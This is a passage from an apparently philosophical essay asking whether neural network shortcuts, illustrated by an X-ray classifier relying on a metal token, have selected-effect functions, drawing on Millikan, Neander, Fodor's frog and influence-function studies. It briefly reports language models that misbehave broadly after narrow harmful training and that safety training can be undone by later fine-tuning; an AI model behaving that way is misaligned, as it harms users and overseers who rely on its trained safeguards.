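The slope also concerns what a change would do, not what the network has done. The two-cue network is a simple example. Let each cue be +1 if it indicates illness and −1 if it indicates health, multiply each by its own weight, and add the results to get a score *s*. The network's probability of illness is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If both weights start at zero, the network doesn't respond to either cue. The slope of the loss is −0.45 for the token's weight and −0.30 for the lesion's, so the first update increases both, the token's 1.5 times as much as the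 lesion's. The network hasn't responded to the token before, so past performance can't explain why it starts to. The update increases the token's weight because responding to the token *would* lower the loss.

That objection is no longer convincing once the response exists. Training ends with weights of about 2.94 for the token (the natural logarithm of 19) and 1.39 for the lesion (the logarithm of 4). The average slope is then zero, but only because the X-rays in which the token matches the label push its weight up, contributing 0.043 to the average, and the few in which it doesn't match push it down by the same amount. If the token stopped predicting illness, as at the new hospital, the slope would become +0.41, and further training would start to reduce the weight almost as fast as it first grew. So the response stays because it keeps lowering the loss, which is the kind of recent maintenance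 that Godfrey-Smith had in mind.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory of this kind to a particular algorithm. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Teleosemantics explains what a representation is about by the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding of "cow" describes how people use the word rather than cows themselves. By the same reasoning, the network's response to the token would be about how tokens and labels went together at one hospital, not about lung disease itself.

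### What the population could be

Garson's definition still needs a population, and there are at least three candidates:

| Population | Variants | What makes some last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions of one network | The weights before and after each update | The update replaces the old weights with the new |
| Connections within one network | Connections with different random starting weights | Training strengthens some and weakens others |
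| Separately trained networks | Different starting weights or designs | Developers keep the best and discard the rest |

Successive versions of a network never coexist, so they can't compete. They fit Millikan's definition better, because it requires only that the comparison include "other things" without the character, and earlier versions that barely responded to the token would count. Each version also closely resembles the one before, because an update changes the weights only a little. Whether that counts as reproduction is partly a matter of taste, since the computer usually just overwrites the old weights.

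The connections within a network are the closest match to Garson's example of the brain. Developers normally start training from small random weights, so a large network begins with many weak and accidental responses. Training makes some of them strong and leaves others close to zero. Unlike the rocks on the beach, the responses also affect how much training strengthens one another. At the start, the slope for the lesion's weight is −0.30. If the network fully learns to use the token before it begins on the lesion, that slope is only −0.057, because the token has left few errors to correct. This reduces the pressure to learn the lesion cue by about four-fifths.

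Selection is easiest to identify among separately trained networks, because the alternatives actually exist. A developer may train fifty networks and keep the one with the best test score. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, describes how Yamins and colleagues chose the best performer among a variety of network designs. Such a choice is clearly selection, but it acts on whole networks. If the chosen network scored highest because of its response to the token, that response helped get the network selected, and everything else in the network was kept along with it.

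The connections seem the best candidate, because they are small enough to correspond to responses and they influence one another. But this influence creates a difficulty that Christie and colleagues raise for evolution. In their example, the Gouldian finch, red-headed birds drive black-headed ones out of nesting holes. Red-heads also fight each other, which leaves them less time for their young, so they do worse as they become more common. The population settles at about three black-headed birds to one red-headed. By the standard definition, the function of the red-heads' hormone levels is to defeat rivals. But that leaves out the balance between the two types, which is what explains why a quarter of the birds are red-headed.

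Saying that the lesion response lowers the loss likewise doesn't explain why it grows so slowly in a network that already uses the token. This limits how much a selected-effect function explains, but the lesion response still has one. On Paul Griffiths's 1993 version, any positive effect counts if leaving it out would make predictions of the trait's frequency less accurate, so even a small contribution is enough. Ordinary training also avoids another of Christie and colleagues' complications. Zebras' stripes may deter flies only while striped animals are rare. As stripes spread, the flies may evolve to prefer them, and the stripes would lose their advantage. This doesn't happen with a fixed set of labelled X-rays, because the set does not adapt to the network.

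### Side effects of training

Even if training selects, it may not have selected for every response the network ends up with. Elber-Dorozko makes a similar point about brains. Neuroscientists train a network on a task, such as recognising objects, and compare its activity with recordings from animals. In the best-known case, Yamins and colleagues used a network to predict about half the variance in the activity of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. The usual explanation is that brain and network have both adapted to the same task. Elber-Dorozko objects that many capacities did not arise through a process that optimized for them. People can play chess, but brains did not evolve for chess, so a program optimized for chess is unlikely to work the way a chess player's brain does.

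Elber-Dorozko compares this to a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator as a model of it. The radiator heats up when connected to electricity, just as the bulb does. But the scientist has missed that somebody designed the bulb to give light, which is why it contains thin wires in a glass tube.

The argument concerns brains, but a network can have side effects too. Suppose training strengthens a detector of sharp bright edges because such edges help to outline lesions. The detector also responds to a metal token, which has the same kind of edges. If the token's position were unrelated to illness at that hospital, this response would be a by-product, like the heart's thump, because training kept the detector for another reason.

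Gradient descent is in one respect better than natural selection at separating what is selected for from what comes along with it. An organism's genes all share its fate, whereas training computes a separate slope of the loss for every weight. However, it doesn't compute one for every response. In a large network, a response usually depends on many weights, and each weight may contribute to several responses, so a weight can grow because of its effect on one response and strengthen another as well.

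To test whether the response to the token is a side effect, we could shuffle the tokens among the training X-rays, so that their position no longer predicts illness, and retrain the network from the same starting weights. If the response develops anyway, it is a side effect. In the two-cue network, the token's starting slope would be zero instead of −0.45, and no response would develop. The original response therefore developed because of the token's association with illness, which makes it a candidate for a function in its own right and would count against calling it an error. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether tokens are a legitimate cue, though retraining a large network for every suspicious feature would be expensive.

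### The same weights with a different history

The best-known objection to selected-effect theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has something in his chest that pumps blood, but on these theories pumping is not its function, because it has no ancestors and no history of selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a more realistic version of the problem, in which an organ that first appears by mutation would also have no function, however much it helped the organism.

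Supporters of the theory mostly accept the result. Butlin agrees that Swampman would not at first be an agent, because agency requires a history of learning. David Papineau, according to the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, replies that the theory is like the claim that water is H₂O. That claim has to fit the world as it is, so an imaginary liquid that behaves just like water is no evidence against it.

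Chance replicas are less far-fetched for a network. If a computer stores each of the two weights in the X-ray network as a 16-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs, and a program that draws pairs at random would eventually draw the trained ones. (For a network with a million such weights, the chance of a match on each draw is one in a number with about 4.8 million digits.) Suppose someone draws a single pair, happens to get the trained weights and installs them without testing. This network gives the same answer as the trained one to every X-ray, but its response to the token has no function. If the program had instead drawn a billion pairs and kept the one with the lowest loss, the response would have a function. The case for that function would be stronger than under gradient descent, because the pair would have been selected over other pairs that were actually drawn.

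Copying is a simpler case. If a second hospital installs a copy of the trained network, the copy's response to the token descends from the original's, and Millikan's 1989 definition explicitly allows for a copy of a copy. The copy's response therefore has the same function, even if the second hospital puts its tokens somewhere else and the response has never helped anyone there. Copying can also add to the history of selection, since hospitals tend to copy networks that work and delete those that don't.

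Developers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Suppose a hospital puts its tokens on the opposite side, so that its network learns a token weight of −2.94 instead of the first network's +2.94. Both networks have a lesion weight of 1.39. Averaging cancels the token weights and leaves the lesion weight unchanged. The merged network therefore ignores the token and is right 80% of the time at every hospital in the example, which many developers would have wanted. Its response to the lesion inherits a function from the two original networks, but its insensitivity to the token has no function, because neither original network had it and nobody selected for it. If the developers had tried several merged networks and kept this one for its accuracy at new hospitals, the insensitivity would have acquired a function then.

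Distillation is harder to classify. Developers train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts from its own random weights, so its parts are not copies of the teacher's. Butlin discusses a similar case, a system that learns by imitating the choices of an agent trained with rewards, and argues that the imitator is not an agent, because the value of those choices explains its behaviour only because they supplied its training data.

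Suppose the student learns from X-rays taken at the new hospital, labelled only with the teacher's answers. The token is useless there, but the teacher still relies on it, so the student learns to rely on it too. This response never improved a diagnosis during the student's training. If it has a function of its own, it is to match the teacher. When both cues wrongly indicate illness in a healthy patient, the teacher gives a 99% probability of illness. A student that gives the same answer has done what training selected it to do, although the diagnosis is wrong.

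Millikan also has a category of derived functions, for things with no selection history of their own that take their function from the mechanism that made them. Christie and colleagues give the example of the stones that a caddis fly larva builds into its case. The training program that produced the student had the job of matching the teacher's outputs, and it would have done so equally well if the teacher had been diagnosing nothing. This counts against the view, which one could argue for, that the student's response derives a diagnostic function from the teacher.

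Papineau's reply is less help here, since copying, merging and distillation are ordinary engineering, not miracles. They also show that a network's functions can't always be determined from its weights. A regulator with only the weights file could work out everything the network will do at the new hospital, but not whether its response to the token came from training on diagnoses, from imitation or from chance. The regulator would need the training records for that.

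*Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests an alternative that wouldn't need them. It calls a thing "historically optimized" if it has an optimizing process in its past, and "structurally optimized" if we can predict a lot about it by supposing that it is good at something. If function depended on structural optimization, Swampman's heart would have a function, and networks with identical weights would always have identical functions. The drawback is that accidents could have functions too. In the post's example, gas particles that drift for an instant into the shape "1+1=2" would mean something.

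The structural test gives a definite answer for the two-cue network. A token weight equal to the logarithm of 19 is optimal only where the token matches the label in 95% of X-rays, or 19 times for every mismatch. Someone who knew nothing about the network's past could infer from the weight that it suits a hospital with that rate. So dropping the requirement of a history does not discredit the token, because the weights are still optimal for the training hospital and not for the new one.

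## The argument that a shortcut is a proper function

Millikan's term for a function that a part owes to a history of selection is "proper function". If training is similar enough to natural selection to produce proper functions at all, there is a short argument that relying on the metal token is one:

1. Training keeps what lowers the training loss.
2. The network's response to the token persists because it lowered that loss.
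3. The effect that explains why a part persists is its function.

The conclusion is that the response's function is to lower the loss, which it does by moving the estimated probability of illness up or down with the position of the token. On this view, nothing in the network has broken when it misdiagnoses half the patients at the new hospital. The response still moves the estimate as it did in training, and although this no longer lowers the loss, that need not be a malfunction. Roloff gives the example of a coffee machine in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. A machine with no coffee in it and a broken machine both fail to make coffee, but only the broken one malfunctions.

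This doesn't mean that anyone should keep the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who rely on such functions regard them as descriptive, so a claim about what ought to happen needs further premises. The argument also doesn't make the network's answers right. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue, proposes that researchers find out what training optimized a network's internal activity to do. One commenter objects that a perception is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, whatever its history. By that test, giving a healthy patient a 99% probability of illness is a mistake. Someone who accepts the argument can agree, but can't call the shortcut a defect in the network.

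Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, defend the third premise with an imaginary rat in a room where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. Only the red things bring a reward, so the brain keeps the red connection and eliminates the blue one. They argue that the surviving connection has the function of causing feeding because that effect led the brain to keep it. They add that on Karen Neander's version of the theory, the connection would not malfunction by responding to an inedible red thing. The token is in much the same position as the colour red in this example.

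Without a restriction, though, the third premise would also give the gas leak the function of poisoning people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wright later required the effect to be a "virtue", which in natural selection means that it is adaptive. The obvious virtue in training is a lower loss. A critic could reply that a lower loss is a virtue only when it comes from recognising disease, but this standard is not part of the training history.

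### Which training examples sustain a response

The second premise is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. The simplest way would be to delete a training example, retrain the network and see what changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. These calculate how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in the average loss. For an example *i* and any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the influence is

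−∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss on that example, which gives the direction the example pushes the weights. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the total loss, which determines how far the weights move when pushed, and ∇φ converts that movement into a change in φ.

For the two-cue network, the calculation is exact enough to do by hand. Let φ be the token's weight, which is 2.94 after training, and suppose there are 10,000 training X-rays:

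| Cues that match the label | Number of X-rays | Change in token weight if one is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7,600 | −0.00007 |
| Token only | 1,900 | −0.00026 |
| Lesion only | 400 | +0.00125 |
| Neither | 100 | +0.00500 |

Deleting an X-ray in which the token matches the label lowers the weight, as the second premise predicts.

But influence functions are reliable only for small changes. Suppose someone deletes 9,000 of the 9,500 X-rays in which the token matches the label, taking the same proportion from each of the top two rows. The token now matches in half of the remaining X-rays, so it no longer helps predict the label. The sum of the individual influences implies that the token's weight will fall only to about 2.00, but retraining brings it to zero. Someone who trusted the estimate would conclude that the response could mostly persist without the correlation.

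The two methods also measure different things. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and retrained from how each example contributed to one particular network. They criticize researchers for often confusing the two. A selected-effect function depends on the actual history of the particular network. Retraining is good evidence about that history, but it produces a different network.

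Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, traced a shortcut much like the token. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square added to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. A standard method for finding which part of a picture led to an answer highlighted the sheep, because the cause of the error wasn't in the picture. Bacha and George then looked for training pictures that pushed the weights in a similar direction to the misclassified picture. The most influential ones showed sheep with the red square, and their influence came largely from the square.

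Their measure leaves out the curvature term, because full influence functions tended to pick out unusual pictures. To check it, they used small photographs of ten kinds of object, kept only some of the pixels in a training picture, took one more training step, and measured the loss on a related test picture. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, the loss fell by an average of 0.078 when they kept the most influential 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. So the method finds pixels that matter to training, although the check covered only one training step rather than the complete training history.

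Influence can also connect examples that don't look alike. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that influence reflects internal mechanisms shared by two examples. But influence results for one network don't necessarily hold for another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies language models that start to misbehave generally after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, and finds that the examples responsible for most of the misbehaviour vary from model to model.

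### What earlier versions of a network show

A response may have begun for one reason and persisted for another. *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient by Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, addresses this problem. The title refers to methods that explain a network from its final state and ignore how it developed. Saphra compares their explanations to "just-so stories" about how the leopard got its spots, and recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Saphra made the point more bluntly to Quanta Magazine (2025): "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". The essay doesn't treat gradient descent as literal evolution. It also grants that some claims can be made without knowing a network's history, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property,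 and that causal claims need experiments as well as observation.

Such studies have become easier because some developers publish their checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the example of Pythia, a family of language models trained on publicly available text. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used these models to track how the influence of one piece of text on another changed during training. At each checkpoint, they sampled many slightly different sets of weights and measured whether the losses on the two pieces of text rose and fell together. They studied induction, a model's ability to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. The influence of repeated sequences on one another began to change by training step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps, and then appeared to decline.

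In a much smaller network that learned facts about animals and plants, Lee and colleagues found that a training example's influence could even change sign. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. They confirmed that timing matters by briefly leaving out an example at different points in training, which made the most difference when the example's measured influence was greatest.

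A network's reliance on a shortcut can also change during training. When Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, it relied on colour early on and mainly on the digit's shape only later, so stopping training early would have kept the shortcut. Training with smaller batches, the groups of examples used for each update, made the network rely less on colour. The premise that training keeps what lowers the loss is therefore only roughly true, since the same data and the same loss can produce networks that depend on different features.

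### Retraining without the correlation

The most direct test of the second premise is to remove the correlation from the training data and retrain the network. Bacha and George did this with pictures of dogs, ships and cars. They put a coloured square on some of the training pictures of dogs, varying the proportion from 0% to 100% in 17 settings, and trained the same small network from scratch each time. When they added the square to test pictures of ships, the network misclassified more of them as the proportion of training dogs with the square increased. The network still recognised dogs without the square unless nearly every training picture of a dog had one.

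At each setting, Bacha and George also took five of the altered ships, found the ten training pictures that contributed most to each error, and checked where the most influential tenth of the pixels lay. A growing share lay inside the square. The influence and retraining results therefore agree, and the second premise is true for this shortcut. But Bacha and George knew what to vary because they had planted the correlation, whereas with an ordinary dataset someone first has to suspect the right pattern.

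Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a harder case, in which nobody planted the feature. Some language models develop components that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Switching these components off damages the model more than switching off others does, but that alone doesn't show why training produced them. Across 25 models that differed only in their random starting points, the strength of this structure did not correlate significantly with how well a model handled grammar. In checkpoints saved during training, however, the structure appeared suddenly after about 20,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply at the same time, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the structure throughout training, grammar remained poor. The comparison of finished models was misleading, probably because the models differed too little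 from one another.

### Ease of learning, by-products and leftovers

Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first, offers a rival explanation to the second premise. Biderman and colleagues describe language models whose predictions first follow the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. Perhaps the token response exists because the token is easy to detect, and its effect on the loss is secondary.

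*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

*β*ₛ(2*α* − 1) > *β*_c

where *β*ₛ and *β*_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and *α* is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. A strong enough signal can thus make up for a weaker correlation. Suppose the token matched the label in only 70% of X-rays but was so conspicuous that the network received it as +2 or −2 instead of +1 or −1. Its starting slope would be −0.40, against −0.30 for the lesion, so the network would learn it faster. Yet the token alone could lower the loss only to 0.61, while the lesion alone could lower it to 0.50.

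In the two-cue network, this head start would not last, because further training finds the best weights for both cues, but it may persist in larger networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input predicts it alone. The training data also contain a simpler spurious feature. The paper proves that when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the network's response to this feature comes to dominate and suppresses its response to the real pattern.

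Ease of learning explains why a network has one response instead of another. The network that sorted stars from moons by position could have lowered its loss just as well by using shape, so the loss can't explain why it used position instead of shape. But using position did lower the loss, and training would not have built up the response without that effect. Similarly, pumping explains why animals have hearts, but not why they have hearts instead of any other kind of pump that would have worked as well. Simplicity bias therefore makes the second premise less informative, but not false.

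By-products are a more serious problem for the argument because they would make the second premise false. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called them "spandrels", after the tapering spaces left when a builder sets a dome on arches. The spaces may hold mosaics, but the builder didn't make them for that purpose. Saphra mentions the human chin as a possible biological example. The token response in the two-cue network is not a by-product, because it would not develop if the tokens were shuffled before training.

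A response can also be left over from an earlier stage of training. Researchers once hoped to interpret networks through neurons that respond to a single class, such as dogs. Biderman and colleagues recount that later work found these neurons harmed performance, and then that they were remnants of early training. Training to reduce the loss accounts for how such neurons arose but not for why they persist. In the two-cue network, further training with shuffled tokens would reduce the weight of the token response, so that response is not a leftover. The second premise is therefore true of the token, but it has to be checked separately for every other suspected shortcut.

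### Deployment outside Normal conditions

Someone who accepts all three premises can still object to using the network at the new hospital. Millikan calls the circumstances in which a part historically performed its function its Normal conditions. She capitalises the word because these conditions need not be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, but meeting one is still a Normal condition for fertilising it. The main Normal condition for the network's response to the token is that the token's position indicates whether the patient is ill.

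Roloff explains that a Normal explanation can be more or less detailed. The least detailed one is only that the token matched the label and so moved the estimate in the right direction. A fuller one also includes why the token usually matched, for instance because technicians put it on the other side when they X-rayed the sickest patients in bed. Technicians at the new hospital don't do this, so the token matches the label there only by luck.

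On this reply, the response still does not malfunction, because whoever installed the network put it where it could not be expected to work. This is useful because it gives a reason not to deploy the network there, based on the network's history rather than on anyone's wishes. But the same reasoning applies to good features. At a hospital where most shadows on the lung are old scars, the response to the lesion would also be outside its Normal conditions. The responses to the token and the lesion then differ only in how many hospitals provide those conditions, and the reply gives no way to decide how many a legitimate feature needs.

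### Selection among finished networks

Which responses survive depends on developers' choices as well as gradient descent, since developers often train several networks and keep the one that does best on held-out test data. If this second round of selection favours responding to the lesion, the argument is based on only part of the selection history.

The developers' choice of network depends on the held-out data. Suppose one network uses both the token and the lesion, and another uses only the lesion. On X-rays from the training hospital, the first scores 95% and the second 80%, so the developers keep the first. On X-rays from the new hospital, the first scores 50% and the second 80%, so they keep the second. If the test set mixes the two hospitals, the lesion-only network scores higher once more than a third of the X-rays come from the new one. With the usual random split, all the held-out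 X-rays come from the training hospital, so the second round of selection strengthens the case that the token response has a function.

A test at the new hospital doesn't always help either. Selection needs variation, and fifty copies of the two-cue network trained on the same X-rays would all end up with the same weights. Every copy would score 50%, so the developers would have nothing better to choose. If the networks do vary, the developers' selection among them can conflict with selection by the weight updates. Selection at different levels also conflicts in animals. Some genes spread by getting into more than half of a male's sperm, although they make him less fertile. Selection still favoured these genes for getting into more sperm. In the same way, a developer's test could count against the token response without removing the function it acquired from the weight updates.

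The reply is strongest when the developers reject every network that relies on the token, because the remaining network's response to the lesion then has a history of success at both hospitals. But that history depends on which hospitals the developers chose to include in the test.

### Functions derived from the training process

Millikan's category of derived functions offers a way to judge the response by a standard that gradient descent didn't set. Some mechanisms have relational functions, which are functions of producing something that fits the circumstances. A chameleon's skin has the function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. The exact pattern it produces on a particular leaf may be new, but that pattern still has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. On Roloff's definition, a product has F₂ as a derived function if

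1. its producer has both F₁ and F₂ as proper functions;
2. the producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁; and
3. the producer made the product in roughly the way it normally performs F₁.

This reply treats the training program as the producer. F₁ is creating responses that lower the loss on whatever data the program receives, and F₂ is giving correct answers about new cases. Programmers have copied and reused such programs because the resulting networks work on new cases, so the programs plausibly have both functions. The response to the token would then inherit the function of helping to diagnose new patients, which it fails to perform at the new hospital. Of the four replies, this one is closest to what critics of shortcuts want to say.

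Garson and Papineau discuss a case that closely resembles the token. Normally, a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Drugs such as nicotine and amphetamines release dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens connections that lead to more drug-taking. On Garson and Papineau's theory, those connections acquire the function of getting the drug. They argue that Millikan's theory can't give the connections a derived function, because the drug bypasses the normal process. Roloff replies that it can, because a product only has to come about in *approximately* the normal way. Similarly, false beliefs still have the function of a belief even though something went wrong in forming them.

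If the token lowers the loss in the way a drug releases dopamine, the response has two functions. One is to follow the token, since training kept it for doing that, and the other is the inherited function of diagnosing patients. The response can perform one while failing at the other. Millikan's theory allows for such conflicts, but it doesn't determine which function should matter more to a hospital.

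The inherited function also may not extend to the new hospital. If programmers reuse training programs because their networks do well on held-out data from the same source, then F₂ is only to give correct answers about cases like those in training. The token does that 95% of the time. The response at the new hospital would then be like a green chameleon that has just stepped onto a brown branch. Anyone who claims that F₂ covers the new hospital would have to show that programmers kept using the program partly because its networks succeed in unfamiliar places. Roloff accepts that a producer without a function has none to pass on, so a completely new kind of training program would set no such standard unless its designers' intentions could provide one.

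### A newer history from fine-tuning

Under Godfrey-Smith's requirement of recent selection, an ostrich's wings do not have the function of flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another way to reach this result. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg divide a part's lineage at the points where selection for an effect begins or ends, and consider only the segment the part now belongs to.

Fine-tuning can create such a break. If the new hospital continues training the network on its own X-rays, each update tends to weaken the response to the token. Whatever remains of the response has lost its old function, like the vestigial wing of an emu, so the hospital can remove it without losing anything that works. But the response still isn't malfunctioning, because it no longer has a function to perform.

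This verdict depends on whether someone chose to fine-tune the network and on which data they used. At a hospital where the token's position also predicts illness, fine-tuning would renew the old function. A new history also doesn't guarantee that the network itself changes as intended. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that biases from early training can persist through fine-tuning, and that further training on harmless data can undo earlier safety training.

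In the two-cue network, a response can lose its function without getting weaker. Suppose the new hospital fine-tunes the network on X-rays without tokens, so the token input is always zero. The slope for the token's weight is then also zero, and the weight stays at 2.94. Recent selection no longer supports the response. Peter Schwartz has proposed that a part can keep its function without recent selection as long as it remains useful, but this response isn't useful either, because nothing triggers it. The hospital's tests would show 80% accuracy, since only the lesion cue would affect the network's answers. If the technicians then started using tokens again, accuracy would fall back to 50%.

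## Functional indeterminacy: when training fits two descriptions

A training history can explain why a response persists without settling what the response is for. The response to the metal token lowered the loss both by following the token and by rising when patients were ill, because the token and illness usually went together at the training hospital. If its function is to follow the token, it works perfectly at the new hospital, but if its function is to respond to illness, it gets half the patients there wrong. Philosophers call this functional indeterminacy and have debated it mostly using the example of frogs.

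### Selection of and selection for

Most of the debate starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who illustrated it with his son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs, with large holes in the discs at the top and smaller ones further down. When someone shakes it, each ball sinks until the holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black. In the 1984 passage, which the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes at length, Sober grants that the shaking selected the black balls just as truly as it selected the small ones. But the toy selects *for* small balls only, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes.

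Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives the biological definitions:

- There is **selection of** a trait if individuals with it have a higher average fitness than individuals without it.
- There is **selection for** a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives in the population.

Only the second definition mentions causes. We could find out which kind of selection is happening in the toy by painting a large ball black and seeing whether it sinks. Retraining the X-ray network on shuffled tokens is the same kind of test, and it indicates that training selected for the response to the token. We still can't tell from this whether the response is for detecting tokens or illness.

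### The frog's detector

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things around it are flies, which it eats. Jerry Fodor, the best-known critic of using selection to explain what mental states are about, simplified the case by supposing that all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving in the frog's habitat. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark moving things. Fodor concluded that we can describe the frog's detector as detecting either, and that nothing in its history favours one description over the other. The choice matters because responding to a drifting speck of dirt is a mistake only if the detector is a fly detector.

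Defining the signal's meaning as whatever sets it off doesn't help. The signal would then mean "fly or speck of dirt", and anything else that triggered it would also become part of its meaning, so no alarm could be false. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Appeals to function were supposed to solve it by separating the causes that determine what the signal means from the rest.

The usual first reply to Fodor is Sober's point that selection can distinguish between two things that always occur together, like the heart's pumping and its thump, if only one of them is beneficial. Fodor later attacked this distinction. He argued that there could be facts about selection for a trait only if Mother Nature had intentions or if there were laws about which traits are fitter, and he believed in neither. Sober points out that Fodor accepts the distinction in his own retelling of the toy example,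 where a filter with round holes lets through marbles that are all both round and red. Fodor agrees that the filter sorts for shape because of how the mechanism works. The filter has no intentions, so it is hard to see why mechanisms in nature couldn't determine what is selected for in the same way.

Sober's reply preserves the distinction, but the distinction doesn't settle the case of the frog. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the frog got fed *by* detecting small, dark moving things. Detecting them and eating something nutritious both helped to cause the selection of the detector, so neither is a side effect like the thump. Karen Neander gives the example of an antelope whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let it move to higher ground, where richer pasture improved its health and its chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for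 all of these effects. The difficulty would remain even if flies and moving dots often occurred separately.

### What the signal means

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the system that aims and fires the tongue. The signal's meaning depends on what it had to correspond to on the past occasions when the consumer benefited the frog by using it. It had to correspond to frog food, since a speck of dirt never nourished a frog. The signal therefore means that there is food, and even a healthy frog is mistaken when it snaps at a speck. Gravity and oxygen were also necessary for the frog to benefit, but Millikan excludes them because they don't vary with the signal.

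Millikan's rule may still put too much into a signal's meaning. An infected fly did the frog no good, and neither did a healthy fly with a crow next to it, so critics suspect that the frog's signal would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga makes the complaint more precise by distinguishing two kinds of indeterminacy. Horizontal indeterminacy is between stages of a causal path, such as an insect and the pattern of light it throws on the retina. Vertical indeterminacy is between properties of the same thing, such as being small, nutritious and not poisonous. Artiga argues that Millikan's rule resolves the first, because patterns of light don't nourish an animal, but not the second, because all of those properties help to explain why the animal benefited.

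Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, narrows the candidates by distinguishing the functions of the animal's parts. Catching a fly, swallowing it and digesting it all serve reproduction, but only catching it is the specific function of the system that aims the tongue. If the stomach then fails, that system has still done its job. Its signal therefore means "flying insect" rather than "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients". Papineau had earlier held that the frog's signal has no determinate meaning, but withdrew this view because of the idea of a specific function.

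That idea comes from Neander, who nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion about the frog. Her rule looks at what sets the signal off. Leaving out a further condition about similarity, a sensory signal R means that C is present if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured it for responding to something nearer in the causal chain, responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

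The first clause rules out "food" as the signal's meaning, because a frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The second rules out "light of a certain pattern". So the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of dirt makes no mistake, but a frog with a damaged brain makes one when it attacks the experimenter's hand.

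Other philosophers combine the candidates or decline to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers most of the positions in this table:

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal means | Is a healthy frog wrong about a speck of dirt? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | Flying insect | Yes |
| Martínez | Fly | Yes |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
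| Dennett, Bergman | Nothing more definite than the history allows | No definite answer |

Bergman compares the indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. This position has the attraction of explaining why philosophers still disagree about the frog after more than thirty years. Artiga objects that the position would probably leave many unconscious states of the human brain without a definite meaning too, which fits badly with cognitive science. But a theory needs to do more than give definite answers. Neander remarked that a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday" would be terrible, even though it would be free of indeterminacy.

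### Two cues that always agree

Fodor's simplifying assumption is unrealistic for frogs, but it holds in some training sets. In the pictures of stars and moons, position and shape both predicted the answer every time. In the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end.

In the two-cue X-ray network, the score is *s* = *w*_L*x*_L + *w*_T*x*_T, where L stands for the lesion, T for the token, and each *x* is +1 or −1. Suppose now that both cues match the label in every training X-ray. Then *x*_L and *x*_T are always the same number *x*, and

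*s* = (*w*_L + *w*_T)*x*

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so networks with weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 all have a loss of 0.049. A test set from the same hospital does not distinguish them either.

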